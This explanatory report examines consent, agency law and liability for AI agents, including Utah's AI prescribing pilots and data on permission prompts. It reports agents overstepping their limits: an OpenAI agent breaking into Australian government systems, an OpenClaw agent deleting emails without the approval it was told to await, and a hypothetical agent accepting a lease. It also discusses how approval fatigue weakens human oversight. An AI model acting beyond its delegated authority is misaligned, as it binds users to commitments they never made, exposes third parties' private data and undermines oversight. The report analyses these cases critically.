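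Better records also reduce privacy. An agent's log can contain its user's emails, medical questions and passwords. An Anthropic representative told the Sydney hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of records of interactions for break-ins like OpenAI's, and had found none on Australian government services. The search was useful to possible victims, but the company could do it only because it had kept the records and could examine them. Hugging Face used its own computers to analyse the attack, and gave privacy as one advantage because the stolen credentials never left those computers.

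Schiavi's publicly named human-of-record would also put some users at risk. A journalist using an agent to research a violent group, for example, would have to reveal her name to the group's website. A number plate is a better model, because other drivers can read the number but need the authorities to find the owner. An independent registrar could hold the names behind agent identifiers and release a name only when a victim shows evidence of harm. The registrar would be an attractive target for hackers and governments, so it should hold as little else as possible, and it does not need the logs.

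### What a state owes to people abroad

The Medicare case involved more than one country. An Australian committee has little power over a witness who stays abroad, and the evidence about an American company's agent may be on servers that only American courts have jurisdiction over. The victims therefore depend partly on what the operator's government is willing to do.

International law does not usually treat a private company's acts as the acts of its home state, unless the state directed or controlled them. But a state can be at fault for failing to prevent harm. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in the United States. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. The court never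 established who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. A state can therefore be liable to foreign victims even when nobody has identified the culprit.

In such cases the state has a duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable measures but not to guarantee that no harm will occur. How far this duty applies to computer networks is disputed. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed only on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. It is also unclear whether an agent that accidentally reads non-public statistics violates another state's rights.

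A government's responsibility, like an individual's, depends partly on what it knew. If OpenAI ran the agent from the United States, the American government could hardly have stopped an intrusion in June that the company did not discover until August. The government has less excuse for failing to prevent future intrusions, because it now knows that agents run by American companies can break into foreign systems. Reasonable measures would include requiring operators to keep logs and notify foreign victims as quickly as domestic ones, helping foreign investigators obtain evidence, and allowing foreign victims to sue in American courts. A government that took these measures would not owe compensation for every accident, just as it does not pay for every crime its residents commit abroad.

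Due diligence requires only what is reasonable given a state's capacity, which partly answers the objection that such duties are too demanding for poor countries that host servers but have no AI regulator. Most of the leading AI companies are in countries with plenty of capacity. Those governments also have an interest in giving prompt notice, because a ministry in another country that finds an unknown agent in its health system or power grid cannot immediately tell a failed test from an attack by a rival state, and it may retaliate before anyone explains.

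## What a user consents to when delegating to an agent

A signed delegation record can prove that a user let an agent send email on her behalf, but not that she agreed to a particular email, because people usually give an agent a goal and leave it to work out the means. Delegation is a form of consent because it permits what would otherwise be an intrusion, such as reading someone's letters. It therefore has a scope (the acts it covers), a duration, conditions and a way to withdraw it. A short instruction to an agent leaves most of these unstated.

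### From an instruction to an unexpected act

Suppose Ana, a translator who rents a small office, connects an AI agent to her email account and lets it read, sort and send messages. She tells it to "handle my inbox" and goes on holiday for a week. The agent archives newsletters and tells clients when she will be back. On Wednesday her landlord emails an offer, open until Friday, to renew her lease for two years at a 12 per cent higher rent. The agent replies that she accepts.

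Ana technically authorised the agent's reply, since she had let the agent send messages and the reply dealt with an email in her inbox. But she never imagined that having it tidy her correspondence could commit her to two years' rent.

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and has long dealt with instructions like Ana's. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this law to AI. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent's authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The agent must also interpret instructions reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask for clarification.

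By this standard, Ana's consent covers archiving newsletters and telling the landlord that she is away. It does not cover accepting the lease, because keeping her inbox in order doesn't require it. The deadline makes little difference, since the agent could have alerted Ana or asked the landlord for more time.

Whether Ana consented depends on what she could reasonably have expected when she gave the instruction, not on how the act turned out. If the landlord had offered a lower rent, she might have gladly adopted the agreement afterwards, but she would not have consented to it in advance. Consent to a goal is generally least likely to cover steps that create a new obligation or cannot be undone, because most people expect an assistant to ask before taking them.

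More detailed instructions would help only up to a point. As Kolt observes, no instruction covers every contingency, and principals sometimes leave instructions vague on purpose because the agent will be better placed to decide. Some computer scientists therefore propose training AI agents to treat their user's goals as uncertain, so that they ask more often. But each question uses up some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

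A clear instruction can also fail. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a security researcher at Meta who told her OpenClaw agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported that it deleted emails anyway. Her consent had an explicit condition, but evidently nothing outside the agent enforced it.

### Actual and apparent authority

Whether Ana consented to the lease and whether it binds her are separate legal questions. Actual authority is what a principal has given an agent, in words or by implication. Apparent authority exists when the principal's own conduct leads someone else to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. If Ana had once told her landlord that her assistant handled the lease, she might have to honour the agreement even though she had privately forbidden the assistant to make it.

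This rule protects people who rely on an agent in good faith, but it is harder to apply when they do not know an agent is involved. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an AI agent today typically presents its user's credentials, so the other party sees only the user and cannot refuse requests that go beyond the delegation. The landlord received a message from Ana's address and had no reason to doubt that she had written it.

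According to *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025), European civil law generally does not enforce an act against a principal if the representative exceeded its powers, unless the representative had apparent authority. American law treats software as the user's instrument, which may make it harder for Ana to argue that the message was not hers.

One remedy is a signed delegation record that the other party can check. The European Union's updated digital identity rules provide for an electronic wallet that can hold such records. Rida's example is a record of an agent's authority to spend up to €100 on someone's behalf. The landlord could have learned from a similar record that Ana's agent had no power to sign leases. The usefulness of these records depends on how many businesses adopt the system, which the EU is still introducing.

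### Why the usual controls on agents work poorly

A human agent knows things that the employer does not, so the employer can't fully judge the agent's ability beforehand or the quality of their work afterwards. Kolt finds the same problem with AI agents. Ana cannot easily tell in advance whether a general-purpose assistant understands commercial leases, and after her holiday she would have to reread much of her correspondence to find out how well it had done. A human agent has a legal duty to tell the principal important facts, but researchers have no reliable way to establish what an AI agent "knows", so it would be difficult to show that it had withheld something.

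Principals usually control agents with incentives, monitoring and penalties. A commission, for example, gives an estate agent a reason to seek a high price. But a commission or a fine would influence an AI agent only if someone trained the agent to value money. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that such training would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives also address the wrong problem when an agent fails through incompetence. Ana's agent misjudged what she wanted and gained nothing from the lease.

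Kolt's doubts about monitoring fit the evidence that human supervisors cannot keep up with fast agents. He adds that some decisions are hard to judge even with a complete record, and that someone still has to act on any problem monitoring reveals.

Kolt's criticism of incentives applies to the software but not to the companies that develop and operate it, which do respond to money, reputation and the threat of lawsuits. Agency law may therefore be more useful as a guide to what those companies owe their users.

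### Whose interests an agent serves

A lawyer or broker owes a client a duty of loyalty, and must put the client's interests first, keep the client's secrets, and not profit from the work without telling the client. AI companies market their products as personal assistants, which may lead users to expect the same loyalty. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, a position paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, argues that this expectation is dangerous. A user who believes the software is legally bound to be loyal may give it confidential information or stop checking its recommendations.

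The paper gives two main reasons why the duty does not carry over. First, several parties control an AI agent's behaviour. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third writes its standing instructions, and the user comes last. When instructions conflict, the developer's generally override the user's. Second, companies can narrow their obligations in their terms of service, for example by capping liability or requiring customers to use private arbitration.

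The paper imagines a literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. An author's legal relationship would be with LitAI, not the software, and only LitAI could owe her a duty. That is sensible, but many users of general-purpose agents have no contract with a firm that has agreed to represent them.

A hidden conflict of interest can also undermine the user's consent. Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives. A shopper who delegates the choice therefore lacks information that would matter to many people, though this does not prove that the agent favours Amazon.

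They propose legislation that would place a duty of loyalty on the developers and deployers of consumer agents, beginning with health care and finance. Within the delegated task, these companies would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that seriously harm the users' interests;
- obtain informed consent before using the data for anything beyond the user's instructions;
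- obtain the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The proposed duty of loyalty would stop companies from exploiting users while still letting them set limits that protect other people. *Agents Aren't Agents* objects that an agent with undivided loyalty to its user would be what O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) call an "AI henchman", which carries out instructions even when they are illegal or harmful. This is a good objection to unconditional obedience, but loyalty does not require that. A lawyer can be loyal to a client and still refuse to forge a document.

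### The life cycle of a permission

*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) describes consent precisely enough for software to track it. In its formal model, each instance of consent has five parts: who gives it, who receives it, the terms they agreed on, the receiver's stated goal, and the action. The terms normally include an authorisation and a commitment. For example, Ana authorises the agent to answer clients, and the agent commits to using that permission to keep her inbox in order.

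An authorisation applies only while its condition *c* is true:

*c* = *s* ∧ ¬*e*,

where *s* is the event that starts the permission, *e* is the event that ends it, and the symbols mean "and" and "not". If Ana's permission starts when she leaves and ends on Sunday night, *c* is true only in between. The table follows such a permission through the model's seven states.

| Stage | Name in the model | Example |
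|---|---|---|
| Request | Negotiating | The agent asks to answer clients |
| Refusal | Deferred | Ana and the agent cannot agree on terms |
| Grant | Active | Ana agrees, with the permission ending on Sunday night |
| Proper use | Honoured | The agent keeps to every term and achieves the goal |
| Expiry without use | Unrealised | Sunday passes and no client has written |
| Withdrawal | Renegotiate | Ana cancels the permission on Thursday |
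| Violation | Violated | The agent answers a client on Monday |

Apeiron and colleagues test the model on a complaint about Facebook's Tag Suggestions, a feature that proposed names for the faces in people's photographs. In their version, a user lets Facebook scan an uploaded photograph to suggest a tag. If Facebook then stores biometric data from the photograph, it violates the consent, because storing is a different action from scanning and the user permitted only scanning. Scanning the photograph without suggesting a tag would also be a violation, because suggesting a tag was the purpose of the permission.

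Time alone does not end consent in this model. A parent who lets a child borrow the car and then falls asleep has not withdrawn permission. The same rule is risky for software because if Ana sets no end date and forgets about the agent, it can still read her mail a year later.

Describing an action is also harder than it looks in the model. The software can check consent only against the descriptions people have given it. If its designers list the action as "send a message" and the resource as Ana's email account, the check allows the agent to answer the landlord, but it blocks the same answer if they list "agree to a lease" and her money. Apeiron and colleagues have not yet tried the model in a working system or with users.

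Permissions become harder to follow when agents pass them on. *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025) describes a person who lets an agent send meeting invitations and allows other agents to forward them. One of those other agents then invites someone the person did not want. Agency law partly addresses this problem. According to Kolt, an agent can usually appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal has agreed, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. Permission to forward an invitation therefore doesn't automatically include permission to choose new guests. If the person withdraws the permission, every agent that received it must also be told.

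### What users do with permission prompts

If an agent asks before each action, nothing happens without the user's specific approval, which seems to solve the problem of scope. Programming agents provide the best evidence of how this works in practice. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts for single actions, but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work.

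A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point either bypassed the prompts or turned off future prompts for commands that control the computer. An earlier study by Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of them, compared with over 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Some of them had apparently changed how they supervised the agent rather than stopped supervising it.

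Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do programming tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that prompts work badly, because it was replacing them. But its competitor Cursor has reported a similar problem. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". It resembles automation bias but is caused more by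 repetition than by trust in the machine.

### Whether habitual approval is consent

Apeiron and colleagues explain that philosophers disagree about whether consent is a mental state, is an act of communication, or requires both. A user who clicks "approve" without reading has communicated agreement but has not formed any attitude to the particular command, so the user has consented only on the second view.

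The communicative view has an advantage in deciding who may rely on an approval, because nobody else can see whether the user was paying attention. But a company that designs the prompts knows from its own data that many users approve by habit, so it cannot reasonably treat the fiftieth click in an afternoon as an informed decision. A user who clicked carelessly may still share responsibility for the result without having consented to it in any strong sense.

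Anthropic's replacement is auto mode, an automated check that lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic made it the default on several of its plans in August 2026 and announced in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working infrastructure themselves.

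The experiment suggests that the check protects users better than their own approvals do when they are tired. But blocking harmful actions does not establish that the user consented to the actions the check allows. Under auto mode, the user approves a general rule about which actions the software may permit, rather than each action. A user who ignored the notice about the new default may not have approved even that rule.

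### Narrow permissions that expire

Alternatively, the user can set a few limits before the work begins. Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials that cover a single task and can be revoked immediately. They would prompt the user only before actions with severe consequences that are hard to reverse.

Suppose Ana's agent handles 300 messages in a week while she is on holiday. If it asked her to approve each one, she would soon stop reading the prompts. She could instead let it answer existing clients until Sunday, forbid it to delete anything, and require her approval for any new obligation. If only four messages might create an obligation, including the landlord's, she would get four prompts and have good reason to read each one. Anthropic's finding that users reject far more plans than single actions fits this approach, although plans may simply contain more to disagree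 with.

Narrow permissions have two weaknesses. Computer systems usually define permissions by function, such as reading or sending, while users care about what an act means. An email program can easily block all outgoing messages, but detecting that "Yes, that's fine" accepts a lease requires software that interprets the conversation, and it may be wrong. Narrow permissions also tend to widen. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules covered whole programming languages, which in practice allows almost anything. An expiry date limits the damage only if users reconsider the permission instead of renewing it out of habit.

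### Why a user cannot consent for other people

Ana's colleague Ben emails her that he will miss a deadline because he is being treated for depression. When a client asks why the work is late, the agent proposes forwarding Ben's email. Ana reads the prompt carefully and approves it. Her consent is informed, specific and freely given, but it does not make the disclosure permissible.

Consent releases someone only from duties owed to the person who gives it. Ana can release the agent's operator from its duty not to read her mail, but the duty to keep Ben's illness private is owed to Ben. If Ana's agreement were enough, people could remove one another's rights by delegating the act to a machine. Apeiron and colleagues include this limit in their model by having an agent identify the owner of whatever it needs and ask that owner before acting. But they assume that everything has exactly one owner,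 and leave shared ownership to future work. Ben's message doesn't fit that assumption, because Ana controls the email account and Ben has a claim over what the message reveals.

An agent needs a third party's permission, or some other justification such as an emergency, when its act would infringe that person's right to control something. It does not need permission merely because its act goes against someone's interests. If Ana's agent books the last seat on a train, the next traveller is worse off but had no right to the seat.

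Under agency law, too, an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. A human agent who defrauds or injures someone is personally liable, even when acting within the principal's authority. That liability gives a human broker a reason to refuse harmful instructions. An AI agent faces no such liability, so the people who build and run it have to restrain it, partly through limits that no user can switch off. This divided control makes the agent less loyal to its user, but it can protect everyone else.

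A better prompt to Ana would not have solved the problem, because she could not consent for Ben. The agent could have asked Ben himself, or told the client only that the work would be late. Such alternatives are harder to find on a power grid. The control-room staff could not consent for the patients either, and they had no time to ask them.

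## Patients' consent when software makes the treatment decision

In medicine, unlike on a power grid, there is usually time to ask the person affected by a decision. But the rules of informed consent assume that a clinician recommends the treatment, explains it and takes responsibility for it. In 2026 Utah began testing software that does much of this work, first for repeat prescriptions and then for first-time ones.

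### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Utah law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates an activity can together waive such rules for one company at a time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows an AI system made by Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

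A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in the patient's health. It approves the renewal if everything fits the guidelines and otherwise refers the patient to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the original list of eligible drugs had 191 entries, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

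In the first phase, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The table converts the state's percentages into counts per 1,000 requests.

| What the system did | Requests | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor did not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
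| Referred the patient to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 thought it overcautious |

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases, which leaves about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither endorsed. This method can only raise the agreement rate, because nobody sought a second opinion on the 655 renewals the first doctor approved. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent review. Automation bias may also have made the reviewers more likely to agree with the software.

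The American College of Physicians wrote to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use. Two doctors can agree on a renewal that later harms the patient, and a doctor who sees only the information the software collected cannot notice questions the software failed to ask. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet.

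### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. The board argued on medical grounds that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment can stay on an unsuitable treatment for years.

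The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every decision. It adds that medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch, and that the system must ask about the matters the board listed. The first point applies only during the first phase, because in the second phase the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review them afterwards.

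The state did make changes. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office, and two drugs have come off Doctronic's list. Doctronic could originally apply to leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines. A good record with blood-pressure tablets therefore no longer counts towards antidepressants.

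### Nolla Health's first-time prescriptions

Renewing a prescription continues a decision a clinician made. In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's app prescribe acne treatments to patients no doctor had examined for acne. The patient photographs their face from five angles and fills in a medical history. The app scores the severity of the acne, chooses a cream or gel and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It must stop or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

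HealthDay (2026) reports that the pilot covers eight topical medicines. It also reports the number of patients in each stage of review. The table compares these stages with those in Doctronic's agreement.

| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| First | Doctor approves every renewal in advance | First 100 patients: approval in advance |
| Second | Doctors review every decision afterwards, for 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients: weekly review afterwards |
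| Third | Monthly review of 5 to 10 per cent | Monthly review of at least 10 per cent |

HealthDay mentions one physician in Nolla's first stage, but the state requires two. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says the app can advance only if the reviewing doctors agree with at least 95 per cent of the prescriptions and it misses no case in which it should have stopped. According to Digital Trends' *A US state just approved an AI doctor*, Nolla claims that clinicians already approve more than 97 per cent of them and make minor adjustments to the rest.

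The second condition is weaker than it looks in a group of 100. If only ten of those patients had a reason to be stopped, and the app stopped all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because an app with that rate would stop all ten about one time in twenty. The final checks could also miss a flaw. If the app writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and a flaw affects ten of them, a random sample of 100 has about a one-in-three chance of including none of the ten.

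Accepting such uncertainty is sensible for acne creams, because their usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The same stages would be hard to defend for blood thinners, two of which are on Doctronic's list.

### What patients are told and what they can refuse

Before a renewal begins, Doctronic must tell the patient four things:

- the company's name and contact details;
- that the patient is interacting with generative AI;
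- how the company will use and share their data;
- how to complain to the state.

The patient must acknowledge these before continuing. Under Doctronic's plan, which is part of the agreement, patients will also consent to take part and can ask for a human doctor at any point. The promise of consent matters because the state's general AI law requires health professionals to disclose their use of AI but not to obtain consent for it, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals*.

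The required disclosures do not include the system's error rate or the current phase of the pilot. Nolla's hundredth and hundred-and-first patients could use the same app on the same afternoon, but two doctors would check the hundredth patient's prescription before it went out, while nobody would check the next patient's until the weekly review. By then, that patient might have used the cream for several days. Patients cannot weigh this difference unless they know which phase applies to them.

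The right to refuse looks stronger, since the state says that patients in every active pilot can request a free consultation with a licensed physician at any hour. How free patients feel to refuse also depends on the care available outside the app. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Someone who will run out of tablets on Friday and cannot see a doctor for three weeks may accept the software reluctantly. Their consent is still valid, because the company did not create the shortage, but it is little evidence of whether they trust the system.

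### Who answers for a wrong prescription

Every prescription in the pilots carries a licensed physician's name, even when no person wrote it. The state says that patients keep all their ordinary legal remedies, and that participating companies must either carry malpractice insurance covering AI or insure themselves. The companies are not allowed to broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use.

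The named physician's position is less clear. The state says the professional standards for the clinicians involved are unchanged, but in Doctronic's agreement the licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules on professional conduct against a provider who only lends their name to the renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. Such a doctor could be sued but could not be disciplined under those rules for that act alone. This is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it means the patient can learn little from the name on the label about who exercised judgement.

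Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether to hold the company to a doctor's standard, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to. Patients could try a product liability claim, but they would have to prove a defect. The agreement may also make evidence harder to obtain, because it excuses Doctronic's system from the ordinary duty of telehealth providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The company has promised, however, to log every decision for review.

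### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026 the office published draft language for a permanent law, which it describes as open to change. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises the draft, which sorts clinical AI into three classes by what happens before a clinician decides.

| Class | What the system does | Where it may operate |
|---|---|---|
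| Assistive | Drafts or suggests, and a licensed provider makes the decision | Anywhere |
| Directive | Acts before a provider has reviewed the action, under an approved written protocol | Only under an agreement with the state |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Only under an agreement with the state |

Review is meaningful if a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it takes effect, and can change or reject it. The draft lists five practices that do not qualify:

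- looking at only some of the outputs;
- reviewing a decision that the patient has already received;
- verifying that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, and nothing more;
- treating a clinician's silence as approval;
- giving the clinician more cases than they can judge properly, or not enough time or information to do so.

By this test, only the first stage of either pilot could count as meaningful review, depending on the workload. A doctor who approves 100 renewals in an hour has 36 seconds for each. The fifth exclusion is the most valuable because it stops a company from satisfying the law with a signature alone. It is also the hardest to enforce, since the draft as summarised doesn't specify a number of minutes or cases. The second and third classes are hard to tell apart. An app that prescribes under a written protocol and is reviewed a week later seems to belong to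 both.

Under the draft, whoever controls a system that acts before review is treated as a health care provider, whom a patient can sue for malpractice. This includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, and the patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. That would answer Mello's question, at least in Utah. The draft doesn't settle what a reasonable provider is when the provider is a software company. A jury might compare the app with a careful dermatologist or with a competing app, and could reach opposite verdicts depending on which it chose.

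The draft would give more protection to clinicians who rely on a wrong output, by presuming that they met the standard of care unless a reasonable provider could have detected the error. The presumption does not extend to the hospital or the developer, which is consistent with the evidence that supervisors often miss a machine's mistakes.

### Whether doctors must disclose their use of AI

The ethical debate about disclosure began with a simpler case, in which a doctor consults an AI system and then makes the decision. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the legal scholar Glenn Cohen examined whether American law already requires the doctor to tell the patient. Some states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, and others what a reasonable patient would want to know. Cohen concluded that under either standard, a patient would usually struggle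 to win a lawsuit over undisclosed AI. He thought the question was harder if the patient had asked, if the system was especially opaque, if it had an outsized role in the decision, or if the hospital used it to save money. A system that renews a prescription by itself clearly has an outsized role.

In *Are Clinicians Ethically Obligated to Disclose Their Use of Medical Machine Learning Systems to Patients?* (2024), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley considers four arguments for a moral duty to disclose, based on risk, rights, materiality and autonomy, and rejects them all. The arguments concern clinicians who use AI, so his objections to each need to be reconsidered when no clinician makes the decision.

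According to the risk argument, patients are entitled to hear about the special dangers AI exposes them to. Kiener, for example, has pointed to cyberattacks, systematic bias and a mismatch between the system's assumptions and the patient's circumstances. The usual objection is that a doctor's judgement also has many hidden sources of error, such as tiredness or an outdated textbook, and doctors are expected to manage these rather than list them. This objection is reasonable when a doctor reviews the software's decision before it reaches the patient. It is much weaker when the software sends its decision directly to the pharmacy, because nobody at the company manages the error beforehand.

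The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. To use that right, patients need to know when AI is involved. One objection is that patients may decline a treatment but have no right to control how a doctor thinks, just as they cannot forbid her to look something up. But software that makes the treatment decision replaces the doctor instead of informing her. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a patient who agreed to an operation by one surgeon had a claim for battery if another performed it without his consent. A prescription involves no touching, so a battery claim would not apply, but the moral point still holds because who makes the decision is part of what the patient agrees to.

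According to the materiality argument, doctors should disclose whatever would matter to a reasonable patient's choice, and many patients say that AI matters to them. The objection to this argument is partly right. People may care about the word "AI" because of a misconception, and a label that frightens them away from a more accurate system does not improve their decision. But whether a licensed person will check the prescription is a fact about a safeguard, and it would be relevant even to a patient with no opinion about AI.

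The autonomy argument concerns values hidden in a system's recommendations. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall has discussed a cancer system that ranked treatments by how far they extended life, although some patients would accept a shorter life with fewer side effects. A critic can answer that a good doctor will ask about such preferences whether or not she mentions the software, but when no doctor is involved, the software has to ask. The critic is right, though, that a notice saying only "you are interacting with AI" would reveal nothing about the values behind its recommendations. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Such tuning involves a value judgement about how to balance access against caution, which the standard notice does not disclose to patients.

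Hatherley also warns that compulsory disclosure could help hospitals and developers avoid accountability, because they could say that the patient knew the system might fail and accepted the risk. This objection is stronger when no clinician is involved, since a company with no doctor to share the blame has more reason to shift it to the patient. But it does not justify withholding disclosure, because a law can require disclosure and also provide that patients give up no legal claims by acknowledging it, as Utah's agreements broadly attempt to do.

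### Consent to an opaque system

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required a full explanation of a decision, which a patient might consider necessary for informed consent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and patients could consent because they knew roughly what it did and how often it caused harm. On this view, a patient needs reliable evidence about results more than an account of how the software works.

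Software can usefully show patients the facts it relied on, even if no one can trace how the model combined them. If the app states that it approved a prescription renewal because the patient has no kidney disease, a patient with kidney disease can correct it. A fluent explanation written afterwards is less useful. It may be only a plausible story about the output, and could make the patient more confident without making her better informed.

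An average error rate can mislead a patient. Suppose a renewal system makes a harmful mistake in 2 per cent of cases, while doctors do so in 4 per cent, whether or not the patient has kidney disease. One patient in ten has kidney disease, and the system errs in 11 per cent of their cases, against 1 per cent for everyone else. These rates do average 2 per cent (0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2), but a patient with kidney disease who relies on that average will choose the option that is almost three times as dangerous for her. She needs the system's error rate for patients like her, along with the rate for the alternative.

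Discussions of consent often leave out the alternative to using the software. For someone renewing a blood-pressure drug, it may be a doctor's appointment tomorrow, a repeat prescription that a busy doctor signs without speaking to the patient, or no tablets for a fortnight. Doctronic's founders stress the last possibility, because missed medication does a great deal of harm. Consent would be better informed if the app briefly told patients how often it is wrong for similar patients, how often doctors are, who will check the decision and what happens if they decline. Utah's published figures are not yet enough for such a statement, because they measure agreement between the system and doctors rather than harm to patients.

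### What patients want

Surveys show reluctance about medical AI, but people's answers depend on what they hear about it. The Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults in December 2022, and 60 per cent said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. In *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nong and Platt report that about 66 per cent of 2,039 adults had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly. That low trust is partly a judgement of the institutions, and better software would not change that judgement.

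People also act on this reluctance. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered more than 200 business students a free stress assessment. About 40 per cent signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with 26 per cent when a computer would. Further experiments suggested that people expected a machine to overlook what was unique about them.

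Robertson and colleagues, in *Diverse Patients' Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Diagnosis* (2023), asked 2,675 people to imagine choosing between an AI clinic and a human specialist. After responses were weighted to match the American population, 53 per cent chose the specialist and 47 per cent the AI clinic. Hearing from their doctor that the AI was proven more accurate multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.48, which would raise a 47 per cent share to about 57. When the doctor nudged them towards AI by presenting it as the established and easy choice, the odds were multiplied by 1.25.

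Evidence of accuracy and nudges have effects of similar size, but they affect consent differently. Evidence gives a patient a reason to accept, while a nudge mostly exploits the tendency to go along with a default. A company that measures only how many patients accept cannot tell whether they responded to evidence or to a nudge. The choices in these studies were hypothetical, and most of the studies predate the pilots. Fierce Healthcare quotes Doctronic's other founder as saying that repeat use is "off the charts", so patients may become more willing once they have tried such a system.

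### Software that asks for consent

A language model can also conduct the consent conversation. *Large Language Model−Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent Documentation for Common Procedures* (Decker and colleagues, 2023) compared one chatbot text with five surgeons' texts for each of six operations, all describing the risks, benefits and alternatives. The chatbot's texts scored higher for completeness and accuracy (2.2 against 1.6). They were also easier to read, though they still required about 13 years of schooling, compared with nearly 16 for the surgeons'.

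The study shows that the existing standard is low, but it evaluated documents, so it does not show that patients understood more. In *Consent-GPT* (2024), Allen, Earp and colleagues add that hospitals often leave consent to junior doctors who have little time and may never have performed the operation. A chatbot could answer questions for hours in the patient's own language, but it could also invent a fact, fail to detect that the patient is frightened, or steer them towards agreeing.

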